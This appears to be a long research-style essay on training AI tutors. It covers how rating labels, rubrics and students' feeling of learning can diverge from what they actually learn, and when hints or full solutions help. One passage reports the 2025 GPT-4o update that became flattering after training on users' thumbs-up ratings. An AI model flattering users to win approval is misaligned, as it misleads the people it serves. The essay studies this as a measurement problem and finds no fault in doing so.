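Prometheus 2, an open model built to judge other models' output, matched the human labels on guidance less often than random guessing among three labels would. The trained model has only 2 billion parameters, but it did better on average than GPT-5 (72% against 66%). Training on examples of how people had applied the four questions seems to have helped more than general ability did. But on a second measure, which gives each label equal weight, the two were nearly level, at 0.60 and 0.58. The trained model may also have learned habits peculiar to this dataset's annotators.

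The criteria in a rubric therefore don't fully determine the scores. Judges also have to learn what counts as guidance, and a few lines of instructions may not be enough to teach them.

### Teaching rubrics also disagree

Asking a judge to score "pedagogy" doesn't settle much either, because different researchers define it differently. Suppose a student writes, "I got (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, so x = −2 and x = −3." The factors are right, but the roots have the wrong signs. The tutor could reply in three ways:

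- "Your factors are right, but x − 2 = 0 gives x = 2. The roots are 2 and 3."
- "Put x = −2 into the equation. What do you get?" (The student gets 20 instead of 0.)
- "Not quite. Try again."

The table applies three published sets of criteria to these replies. Another judge could easily move some of the scores by a point.

| Criteria | Correction with both roots | "Put x = −2 into the equation." | "Not quite. Try again." |
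|---|---|---|---|
| Naeem and colleagues' four questions, out of 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Guidance and not revealing the answer, out of 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Check for leaked answers | Leaks | Probably leaks | Doesn't leak |

The correction scores best on the four questions because it identifies, locates and explains the mistake. It loses points only for leaving the student with nothing to do. None of the questions covers whether the tutor held back the answer.

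*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) uses these questions to compare 2,444 replies from expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models. Experts scored above novices, and the best models came close to the experts. But the models generally pressed students less than the experts did to check their accuracy or explain their reasoning. Replies that did press students tended to score higher, although a model can make up for pressing less by explaining the mistake well.

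The second row comes from a rubric for feedback on students' work in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026). One criterion gives 2 points for clear, specific guidance. Another gives 2 points for not revealing any of the answer that the student doesn't already know, and 0 for giving either the full answer or an incorrect one. NVIDIA's raters, who scored how completely replies finished the task, would give the full solution to a plain exercise their top score.

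*EduFair-Bench* (2026) has the strictest standard of the three. Its prompt instructs a model judge to mark a leak if the tutor reveals "ANY content the student should have derived", and to choose "leak" when in doubt. Leaks include naming the key concept, doing part of a calculation, and giving a hint so specific that it allows only one next thought. The suggestion to put x = −2 into the equation probably fails, and so would "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?" Telling the student to try again is one of the few replies that pass. Under the same prompt, the judge separately scores whether the reply leaves the student with something specific to do. "Try again" doesn't, so it wouldn't necessarily do well on the full rubric.

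A developer who replaced "helpful" with "good teaching" in the guidelines would therefore still have to decide how much a hint may reveal. A reward model trained only on the leak check could teach the assistant to give useless replies to students who are really stuck.

### Different people or a different question

The evidence weakly favours the question over the full correction. For the student with the wrong signs, the full correction scores highest on one published set of teaching criteria, and the prompt to test x = −2 scores highest on another. In the arena, educators who had played the learner ranked ChatGPT-4o differently from those who reviewed the conversations. In Pal Chowdhury and colleagues' study, people with teaching experience disagreed so often that hiring teachers wouldn't by itself give a developer one consistent set of preferences.

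Neither study compares teachers with general raters, though. A study that would settle the matter would ask teachers and raters without teaching experience to judge the same replies, with one question about teaching and one about helpfulness. If the share of general raters preferring the hint rose from 20% on the helpfulness question to 70% on the teaching question, as in the invented example, developers could collect teaching labels from the raters they already employ.

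Teachers would probably still do better on some judgments. General raters can check whether a reply gives away the roots, but it is harder to predict whether a student who wrote x = −2 and x = −3 will put −2 into the equation, see that the result isn't 0 and find the sign error, or will just give up. In TutorMoments, an evaluation that the research institute Ai2 (2026) released as a preview in August, experienced mathematics teachers find the points in real tutoring sessions where the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier to start and pushing the student to do more of the reasoning. General raters can learn from a rubric that this choice matters, but they may need experience with students to predict which option will work.

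## Learners' ratings compared with what they learn

Students soon find out whether a hint works, so a developer could ask them for ratings instead of asking teachers to predict what students will do. Student ratings are also free, since chat assistants already put a thumbs-up button under each reply. But students often misjudge how much they have learned, and they tend to overrate smooth teaching.

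### The feeling of learning

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same physics at Harvard. In week 12 of two introductory courses, students were randomly split into two groups for two classes. One group had a lecture on the first topic and an active class on the second, and the other group had the reverse. The slides and handouts were identical. In the lecture, the instructor solved sample problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried the problems in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions, and then the instructor gave the same full solution.

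At the end of each class, the 149 students rated their feeling of learning, using statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", and then took a 12-question test. After the active class, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their feeling of learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

A standard deviation measures how much students typically differ from one another. If test scores and students' ratings of their own learning both follow a bell curve, a student from the active class would outscore a student from the lecture in about 63 of 100 random pairings, but would report learning more in only about 35.

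Students in the active class only had to try the problems first, and that was enough to lower their ratings. Both groups ended up with the full solution, so the experiment doesn't compare hints with answers. For the quadratic, the active approach would be like asking for two numbers that multiply to 6 and add to −5, waiting for an attempt, and then giving the roots whether or not the student found them.

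Interviews with 17 of the students suggest why. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, 14 described frustration or confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Across the whole group, students who thought the instructor was effective rated their feeling of learning 0.51 standard deviations higher. Once Deslauriers and colleagues controlled for this, the type of class no longer predicted the feeling of learning. Students' ratings seem to reflect how smoothly the class went. A fluent worked solution to an equation has the same advantage over a question that the student can't answer immediately.

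Students who already knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately. If that holds elsewhere, students who know less, and so need a tutor more, are probably also worse at judging how much a tutor has taught them.

In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classrooms with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based classrooms. That fits the Harvard result, although it is an association and the classes may have differed in other ways. But the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more in the active sessions. They had at least a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning, or the material may have suited active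 learning.

Students sometimes prefer courses that include lectures and also learn more from them. In *Comparing active teaching to hybrid lecture-based method for learning radiology basics*, students rated a course that included lectures 9.4 out of 10 for satisfaction and a fully active one 8.0. The students who had lectures also improved more, both immediately and on a later test. In Allen and Baughman's (2016) *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, students ran a short experiment and analysed their own data in one version of a workshop, and used ready-made data in the other. The hands-on version was associated with more knowledge and confidence but no better evaluations, though only 39 students filled in the questionnaire.

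So a developer can't correct for students' bias by simply reversing their ratings.

### Course evaluations and later exams

For decades, universities have asked students to rate their teachers, which gives researchers more data than any experiment with AI tutors. Deslauriers and colleagues warn that these evaluations could favour worse teaching. They cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Uttl, White and Gonzalez, who wrote in its subtitle that ratings and student learning "are not related".

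In their 2016 review, *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, Kornell and Hausman found that the relationship between ratings and learning depends on when students are tested. Students of highly rated teachers tended to do better on the exam at the end of the same course, but students of lower-rated teachers tended to do better in later courses that built on the material. Kornell and Hausman suspect that a more demanding course can lower a teacher's ratings while preparing students better for later courses.

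Students rate an answer well before they take either exam. A student who gives a thumbs-up after reading "x = 2 or x = 3" hasn't yet tried to solve another equation.

### Two AI tutors in a Turkish high school

The KAIST analysis of coursework conversations found no significant link between how much help students received and their exam results, but those students had chosen how to use the assistant. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues assigned the help at random in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which PNAS published in 2025.

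They worked with about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in total. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, which together covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. Each session had three parts:

1. The teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board.
2. Students worked through practice problems, with help that depended on their group.
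3. Students took an exam with no books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem resembled one of the practice problems.

The practice and the exam both counted towards grades. One group of classes had only their notes and textbook. Another used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which had the same interface and model but longer instructions. Bastani and colleagues gave it the teachers' solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and told it to give hints in small steps and never the full solution.

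One problem asks for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student hadn't started, GPT Tutor had to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. GPT Base's instructions also described its job as tutoring, but told it to follow the student's instructions carefully.

The table shows the results, adjusted for earlier grades and for differences between teachers, sessions and graders.

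| Measure | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with help (out of 100) | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam score, without help (out of 100) | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| How well students thought the exam had gone | | About the same as with no AI | Better than with no AI |
| Extra exam time students would give up to have GPT | | 2.2 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had the textbook and no AI. That is 5.4 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the data are compatible with a loss of about 1 to 10 points. Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the textbook group, so the guardrails prevented the loss, but the practice gains did not carry over to the exam.

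Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a crutch. In the first session, 38% of students' opening messages to it just repeated the problem and another 29% asked for the answer. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. If students had studied the faulty solutions, they should have repeated the mistakes in the exam, so they were probably copying without reading closely. Students using GPT Tutor increasingly tried problems themselves, and by the fourth session their most common type of opening message was an attempted answer.

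After each session, the researchers asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done on the exam. GPT Base users gave about the same ratings as students without AI, although their exam scores were lower. GPT Tutor users rated their exam performance higher than students without AI did, although they scored no better. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school, even high achievers were too optimistic.

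Students who used GPT Tutor valued their practice sessions more than students without AI did, while students who used GPT Base showed no clear difference. GPT Tutor's students would also have given up more exam time to keep access. This suggests that students don't always prefer the tool that gives answers. A developer choosing between the two tutors on these figures would probably have picked GPT Tutor, which was the better choice. But students overvalued both tools compared with having no AI.

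No student used both tutors, so students with GPT Tutor may not have known what the other one offered. GPT Tutor was also more reliable, because its instructions contained the correct solution, and students may have valued this accuracy more than the hints. The experiment can't separate the effects of accuracy and hints on learning either. Current models solve far more school mathematics correctly than GPT-4 did in 2023, so a plain chat assistant today would probably raise practice scores and students' approval further, though copying a correct solution may teach no more than copying a wrong one.

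### Equal learning with better ratings, and the reverse

Learners can rate one kind of help higher than another even when both teach equally well. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) paid college students in the United States to take a short online lesson on how words and pictures help people learn. Some students received fixed feedback written by educators, while others received feedback that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote about their own answers, with a matching lecture slide and optional audio narration. Both groups learned about the same amount between a pre-test and a post-test. The students who received AI feedback rated it higher for clarity, specificity, conciseness, motivation and satisfaction, and said it took less mental effort.

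Training on these ratings would favour the AI's style of feedback, even though test scores give no reason to prefer either style. Giving students the style they like does no harm if both teach equally well. It becomes a problem if training for higher ratings exaggerates that style and students learn less.

Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, studied 885 college students who were training to be tutors. The students could request feedback from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on how they would respond to a pupil, and those who rated it overwhelmingly called it helpful. After the researchers adjusted for which students tended to request feedback, it had a statistically significant benefit in only two of the seven lessons. It may also have helped in other lessons, since some had few participants. Still, a developer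 could have learned little from the ratings about which lessons it helped in.

Learning can also improve without any change in ratings. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes, such as coaches that ask questions, practice tutors and simulated clients. The trial involved 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics courses, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers randomly chose which classes introduced the tools immediately and which waited a term, and compared exam results with those from earlier years.

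Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Course evaluations fell by 0.11, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 0.31 to a rise of 0.10, so they may not have changed. A university that relied on its evaluations would have concluded that the tools had no effect.

When Li and colleagues asked students in the AI classes directly about the tools, the answers were much more positive than the course evaluations. Students who said the tools had improved their educational experience outnumbered those who said the opposite by 16 to 1. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a student can like a practice tool without thinking better of the course. But a developer who used only the direct question would get a very positive result for almost any tool, while using only the evaluations might miss a real improvement. The direct survey also covered only the classes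 with AI, and about 41% of their students answered it.

Most of these instructors had students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before receiving an answer. One student liked getting hints for homework questions before the answer, but far more comments praised the chance to practise and prepare for exams. Students seem to have cared more about having plenty of exercises than about how the tool handled the answers.

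In some studies, students like the more effective teaching. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, described an experiment in which fewer than 200 Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as in their usual class, in less time, and reported feeling more engaged. One of the researchers, Greg Kestin, had also worked on the 2019 study of feeling of learning, which found students' impressions misleading.

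Engagement may not change when learning does, though some developers might prefer to measure it because they can count messages and logins without asking anyone for a rating. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on a University of Maryland experiment in which 15 of 30 professors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their classes. Engagement and grades both suffered, so a drop in engagement would have been a useful warning. In the trial across 19 universities, learning rose while engagement showed no detectable change. Barshay also reports that middle school pupils who practised more with another tool scored higher on a year-end mathematics test similar to state-wide tests, but those pupils may just have been more motivated.

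### Effort and stress

Students might rate a guided reply lower than a complete answer because it takes more effort and feels hard. In a University of Cambridge study published in the *British Journal of Educational Technology* and reported by News Anyway, Megan Ennion, Ros McLellan and their team gave 149 students aged 16 to 18 mathematics problems that were deliberately harder than their course. Each student got help from a human tutor, the AI tutor Khanmigo Lite, or a search engine with its AI features turned off. Both kinds of tutor were supposed to guide students without giving them the answers.

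| Measure | Human tutor | AI tutor | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who felt stressed afterwards | 5.8% | 19.2% | 32% |
| Fall in perceived difficulty from the first round to the second (5-point scale) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Each group had about 50 students, so the first row represents roughly 3, 10 and 16 people. By the end of the second 20-minute round, students with the AI tutor reported trying significantly harder than those with a human tutor, but the human-tutored students attempted the most problems overall.

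If holding back the answer were enough to cause stress, both tutored groups should have felt it. The researchers think that human tutors are better at noticing confusion and frustration, and at withdrawing help as a student gains confidence. If so, low ratings for a hint may reflect a badly chosen hint as much as a dislike of hints. The reported results cover effort, difficulty, stress and the number of attempts, but not what students could do later without help, so they don't show whether the extra effort with the AI helped them learn. The experiment also took place in one session at one college.

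### Expert approval in StudentBench

Developers could avoid students' biases by asking experts to rate tutors, but experts may also miss what students learn. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared learning gains with expert ratings for the same AI models. The study tested 2,383 students on new questions modelled on the GRE, a US graduate school admissions exam.

Participants took a 27-question pre-test in mathematics or verbal reasoning. They then spent an hour chatting with one of 13 AI tutors, talking to an expert human tutor on a live video call, or, in the control group, watching unrelated videos. Afterward they took a post-test with different questions. Former GRE question writers wrote both tests, and none of the tutors saw the post-test.

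On average, the AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, which is between one and two extra correct answers. They raised scores by 0.58 points less than the human tutors, with a plausible range from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. Northcutt and colleagues call AI and human tutoring equivalent because this range lies within a margin of 4.09 points that they chose as small enough to ignore. That margin is generous, since it is two-thirds of the AI tutors' gain over the videos, but the largest shortfall in the plausible range is only about a third of that gain. The claim of equivalence holds for mathematics and for both subjects combined, but not for verbal reasoning alone.

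In a separate study, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of lesson plans that the AI models had written from students' pre-tests. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the tutors' choices into scores. Anthropic's models, especially Opus, did well on lesson plans, practice problems, and an automatic count of teaching behaviours in the conversations.

The learning gains don't follow the same order. A different model had the highest average gain in each of the test's seven areas. Among the strongest quarter of mathematics students, four of the five highest average gains came from Google's Gemini models. Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest model at about 7 cents a session, produced gains statistically equivalent to those from human tutors. Experts may therefore prefer lesson plans for qualities that make little difference to scores after an hour.

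Chance could also explain some of this mismatch. With about 150 sessions per AI tutor, the difference between two tutors' average gains has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points, more than half the benefit of tutoring. Gemma's result is also only just significant (p = .044), and the researchers tested many tutors without correcting for the number of tests. The experts' comparisons separated the models much more clearly, partly because thousands of comparisons cost the same as far fewer hour-long sessions. This is one practical reason developers rely on ratings, even though a less precise measure of learning may be more useful.

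The experts also judged a plan before they could see any student learn from it, a limitation they share with raters who judge a single reply. Students and experts agreed more about accuracy. Students tended to click the button for disputing an answer less often when they used the AI tutors whose mathematics problems the experts preferred.

Handshake AI ran the study and recruited participants through Handshake's own platform. Its researchers present the result as a step towards a "singularity" for human intelligence, but one hour of exam preparation is weak evidence for such a large claim. They have released the data, so others can check the analysis. Participants took the post-test right after the tutoring, so the study can't show whether students of the AI and human tutors would still score about the same a month later. The Harvard lectures and the Turkish exams have the same limitation.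 The trial across 19 universities is stronger on this point because it used course exams.

### When a thumbs-up becomes a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the assistant had become too flattering and agreeable. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept the flattery in check.

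That failure concerned agreeableness rather than homework, and OpenAI didn't say how the ratings affected replies to students. The failure still shows that at least one major developer has used ordinary users' ratings as a training reward, and that the effect was hard to predict.

Suppose a developer built preference pairs from test scores in the Harvard experiment, pairing one student from each kind of class. The active class would win about 63% of the pairs, a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.52 in its favour. If the developer used the students' feeling of learning instead, the lecture would win about 65%, a gap of 0.64 in the other direction. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, training on test scores would multiply the odds of active teaching by about 180, while training on feelings would divide them by nearly 600. These figures are only illustrative, since a class isn't a chat reply, but a modest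 bias in the ratings is enough to reverse what the assistant learns.

Users also decide whether to rate a reply at all. In an invented example, an assistant gives the guided reply to 1,000 students, and it works for 600 of them. Most of the 600 find the roots and go on to the next exercise without rating the reply, and only 20 press thumbs-up. Of the 400 who get stuck or lose patience, 30 press thumbs-down. The guided reply's approval rate is therefore 40%, although it worked for 60% of students. If the assistant gives the roots to another 1,000 students, and 40 press thumbs-up and 10 press thumbs-down, the complete answer's approval rate is 80%. Neither rate measures how many of the 2,000 students could solve the next equation without help.

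## When a complete answer helps a learner more than a hint

In the Turkish high school, students who practised with an unguarded chat assistant later did worse on the exam than students with only a textbook. A developer might respond by telling raters to prefer the guided reply whenever the user is a student. Some tests of AI tutors already favour guided replies. *When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scoring model in MathTutorBench learned to prefer scaffolding to giving the answer, and that MRBench marks tutors down for revealing it. Neither test checks whether holding back suited the student at that moment, even though some students can't use a hint yet and others don't need one.

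### Too little help and too much

On its page about the assistance dilemma, the research centre LearnLab calls the balance between too little help and too much a central battleground of the "education wars". One camp favours more assistance, through direct instruction and drill, and the other favours less, through discovery and learning by doing. LearnLab expects the best level of help to depend on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows, and doesn't expect either camp to turn out to be right.

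To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a student gains 1 unit of learning by finding the next step, 0.4 by studying a full solution, and nothing by staying stuck. A hint that leads the student to the next step with probability p yields p units on average, so it teaches more than the solution only when p is above 0.4. The hint "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?" might work one time in ten for someone who has never factored a quadratic, and eight times in ten for someone who has already solved a few.

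The assistant can also give the solution after a hint fails. If the student loses 0.2 units in time and patience on the failed attempt, the hint is worth p + 0.2 × (1 − p). The hint is then better than giving the solution first when p is above 0.25. This option raises the value of a hint, but the beginner with p at 0.1 should still get the solution first.

### Learning from full solutions

The calculation holds only if students learn something from reading a solution. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s with worked examples, which are problems with step-by-step solutions written by an expert for learners to study.

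*The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) reports the classic experiments. Some students studied worked examples, and others solved the problems themselves. Studying an example took much less time than solving a problem, and the students who had studied examples then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mathematical errors. In the last of the five experiments, which held study time equal, they took about half as long on similar test problems and made about a fifth as many errors, according to Andy Matuschak's published reading notes.

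The benefit appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. A student who has studied the solution to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 might do better on x² − 7x + 12 = 0 but no better on 2x² − 5x + 2 = 0. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners know algebra as a small number of familiar patterns and need a lot of practice on varied problems before they grasp the general rules.

The usual explanation is that beginners search for a solution by comparing the equation with the goal and trying moves that might close the gap. Likourezos and Kalyuga write that this puts a heavy load on an inexperienced learner's working memory. That leaves little room for noticing the pattern that would solve the next problem. *Learning from Examples*, a research review by Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), describes students with ordinary exercises falling back on trial and error, while students who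 had seen worked examples often used more efficient strategies.

Sweller and Cooper, though, compared full solutions with unaided problem solving, whereas a guided reply gives the learner some help. The experiments in *The worked-example effect* come closer to the choice an assistant faces. They used a Cognitive Tutor, a program that gives students feedback on each step and hints when they ask. One group used the standard program, and another used a version with faded worked examples, which leave more and more steps to the student. In the first experiment, the students with examples learned about as much in less time. In the second, they again took less time and also gained a deeper conceptual understanding.

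A worked example shows steps that a student can study, so "x = 2 or x = 3" alone isn't one. The experiments also usually gave students something to do with the example. In one design that Atkinson and colleagues describe, students got six pairs of geometry problems, with the first of each pair already solved and the second left for them to solve. An assistant could copy this by factoring the equation, giving both roots and then setting a similar equation for the student.

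Even a full solution can be hard to learn from. In that geometry experiment, students whose worked examples made them match a diagram with separate text did no better than students who solved every problem. The worked-example group was also slower on the test afterwards. When the researchers wrote the explanations into the diagram, the advantage of worked examples came back. A long reply that explains factoring in one place and does the algebra in another may have the same problem.

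Demonstrating a whole solution can fail to teach it. VanLehn (2007) recounts a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". The children learned most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. A child can't look back at a demonstration the way a student can reread algebra on a page, but the result is still a reason not to give every beginner the whole solution and stop there.

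The timing of the test also matters. Matuschak summarises experiments by Yeo and Fazio (2019) in which students either studied worked examples or practised recalling them. Studying was better for solving new problems soon afterwards. Practice was better after a longer delay, but only when the problems kept the same format. A student with an algebra test in the morning may do better to study a few good solutions, but should probably practise if the test is next month.

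### When the advantage reverses

Worked examples stop helping as learners improve. Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) gave apprentices in mechanical trades a series of worked examples or problems to solve. Inexperienced apprentices who studied the examples did better on later tests and reported less mental effort. Once the apprentices had more experience, the examples became redundant and problem solving worked better. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003), in *The expertise reversal effect*, found the same pattern for several other teaching techniques that reduce the load on beginners.

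Atkinson and colleagues connect the change to stages of learning a skill. A learner starts by copying a known example, then works from rules they can put into words, and only later solves familiar problems quickly and without much thought. Examples matter most in the first stage and at the start of the second, and reaching the last stage takes practice.

In the invented figures, learning from the solution was worth 0.4 to every student. The reversal suggests that it's worth less to an experienced student, who already knows what the solution teaches. The hint about the two numbers may not help that student either, since it gives away the only step they still had to think about. A better reply could be a harder equation, or a question about why the roots have the opposite signs to the numbers in the factors.

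### What teachers marked in real tutoring sessions

TutorMoments, Ai2's evaluation of AI tutors, is based on the idea that the right amount of help changes during a lesson. Its transcripts come from online mathematics tutoring for American pupils in grades 2 to 7, most of whom attend schools with many low-income families. Twenty-seven teachers read the transcripts and marked 1,536 moments in 122 sessions, including missed chances to help or challenge the pupil. They described in their own words what the pupil needed, what the tutor did and how it turned out. A language model then classified each description of the pupil's needs as calling for support (scaffolding) or more challenge (rigor).

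An average of 3.5 teachers described each moment, and the majority decided whether it was labelled as one for support or one where the pupil was ready for more challenge. After leaving out ties, the researchers had 738 moments for support and 260 for challenge, a ratio of nearly three to one. The moments were chosen for their interest, so the ratio doesn't describe tutoring in general. Support also needn't mean a complete answer, since it includes hints, simpler versions of the problem and demonstrations.

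To test a model, Zhang and colleagues stopped the transcript at one of these moments and had the model tutor for three turns, with another language model playing the pupil. They used all 260 moments for challenge and a random 260 of those for support. The plain instructions told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring, and the detailed ones explained the trade-off between helping and challenging. Each cell below gives the percentage of moments a model handled well, first with the plain instructions and then with the detailed ones.

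| Tutor | Gave support when needed, without overdoing it | Challenged when the pupil was ready, without over-helping | Avoided over-helping, all moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5 → 85.8 | 20.8 → 83.1 | 46.2 → 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 → 83.1 | 8.5 → 79.2 | 43.7 → 91.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5 → 71.2 | 8.8 → 49.2 | 37.9 → 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7 → 89.6 | 22.3 → 71.2 | 54.6 → 85.4 |
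| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3 → 88.5 | 15.8 → 64.6 | 59.8 → 81.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 26.9 → 77.3 | 4.6 → 53.1 | 17.3 → 66.5 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18.1 → 73.8 | 2.3 → 40.4 | 18.8 → 59.8 |
| Human tutors | 45.8 | 18.2 | 49.6 |

With plain instructions, the seven models over-helped in about 60% of moments on average and challenged pupils appropriately in about 12% of the moments that called for a challenge. They were capable of better, since a longer prompt raised every score. The human tutors' low scores don't show that the models teach better than people, because the teachers were looking for moments where the human tutor could have done better.

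The middle column counts a challenge only if the model didn't over-help anywhere in its three turns, so GPT 5.5 may have challenged pupils in more than the 12 of 260 moments behind its 4.6%. The scoring is also noisy. In a separate check, the model that scored the replays found only 55% of the challenges that teachers had recorded, which probably lowers every figure in that column. In the same check, at least one teacher had mentioned 72% of the over-helping it reported, but two or more had mentioned only 36%.

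Another measure compares a tutor's mix of moves in the two kinds of moment, with 0 meaning the mix was the same in both. The human tutors scored about 0.18, and GPT 5.5 scored 0.05 with plain instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 0.18 with either set of instructions, even though its score for challenging pupils quadrupled with the detailed ones. The detailed instructions may have led it to challenge everyone more, because the scoring didn't penalise a model for challenging a pupil who needed support if it also gave that support.

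The teachers' notes show that a hint can be too much help. In one session, a pupil starting a new problem said they didn't need help, but the tutor took them through every step with guiding questions. A teacher called this over-scaffolding, because it took away the pupil's chance to make sense of the problem and the tutor's chance to see what the pupil understood. By that standard, asking "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?" could be as much of a mistake as giving the roots.

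### Four people with the same equation

A student whose first quadratic is x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can't do much with the hint "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?", because nobody has told them why those numbers matter. Research on worked examples favours a complete answer here, one that factors the equation, explains that a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, and gives both roots. The assistant should then leave x² − 7x + 12 = 0 for the student to try.

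When a student is stuck after three tries, the choice between a hint and a full solution depends more on what the student tried than on the number of tries. Suppose a student factoring x² − 5x + 6 = 0 tried 1 and 6, then −1 and −6, then 2 and 3. The last pair has the right product but a sum of 5 instead of −5, so the student only needs to change the signs. "Your second try used two negative numbers. Could that help here?" is probably enough. Another student might divide everything by x, then take the square root of each term, then guess x = 1. This student doesn't have a method, and a fourth hint would prolong the guessing. A full solution would help more, and the assistant could also point out where the first attempt went wrong.

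The adult with the builder's bill has no test to prepare for and should get the roots.

The student who writes "Just give me the answer" is the most contested case. The argument from autonomy is that people are entitled to decide what to learn and how to spend their time, and they know more about their situation than the assistant does. The student may already understand factoring and want to check the last line, or may have two other assignments due. A refusal also puts the assistant's guess above the student's judgement, and it achieves little if another chatbot will give the answer in seconds.

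But asking for the answer may not serve the student's own goal, such as passing tomorrow's test, and students often misjudge how much they are learning. A good human tutor would remind the student about the test, and might ask for one more try, instead of simply giving the answer.

That reply is a better argument for a reminder than for withholding the answer. People sometimes choose against their goals, but the assistant can't infer from this that a particular user is doing so now, and the user bears the consequences of a wrong guess. Withholding is easier to justify when somebody else has a legitimate say. A school that sets up a tutor to give only hints has made a decision about its own pupils, many of them children, and OpenAI's garden example follows the same reasoning. Without such an arrangement, the assistant should give the worked solution to a student who asks for it outright, and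 can add a similar equation for practice.

The autonomy argument is weaker as a defence of giving complete answers by default. A student who writes "Just give me the answer" has rejected a hint, but one who writes "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" may have copied the textbook's wording without thinking about what kind of help they wanted.

### What this means for labels

Whether a complete answer or a hint is better depends on what the learner knows, has tried and wants, and a rater who sees one line of text usually knows none of this. Teachers find the judgement difficult even with much more information. The sessions in TutorMoments average 384 turns, and the teachers could read the pupil's mistakes and see how the tutor's choice worked out. When more than one teacher commented on whether a moment called for support, they all agreed only 68% of the time, and for challenge they all agreed 63% of the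 time.

In the invented learning values, the hint is worth 0.1 to beginners and 0.8 to students with some practice, while the solution is worth 0.4 to either group. If 60% of the students who send the equation are beginners and 40% have some practice, the average is 0.40 when everyone gets the solution and 0.38 when everyone gets the hint. A rater who prefers the solution is therefore right on average but wrong about the 40% with some practice. Reversing the label would barely change the average, but the beginners would lose out instead.

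If each student gets the reply that suits them, the average is 0.56. A developer could get closer to that by collecting labels on conversations that include the student's attempts, and by telling raters what the student already knows. But the assistant needs the same information when it replies, and sometimes it can only get it by asking "How far did you get?" On these figures, the question is worth asking if the student answers accurately and being asked sets the student back by less than 0.16 units.

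## What happens when the training labels reward teaching

If labels that favour finished work make assistants give away answers, then labels that favour teaching should make them do it less. Since 2024, several teams have trained models on labels that reward teaching. Most were trying to build better tutors, not to test this explanation, but their results are relevant to it.

If a model learned to give hints from new labels, that wouldn't prove it had learned to give answers from the old ones, because it could have picked up that habit from web pages. We would learn more if the new labels changed nothing, because then the old ones probably didn't matter much either.

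### Pairs built from a tutor's moves

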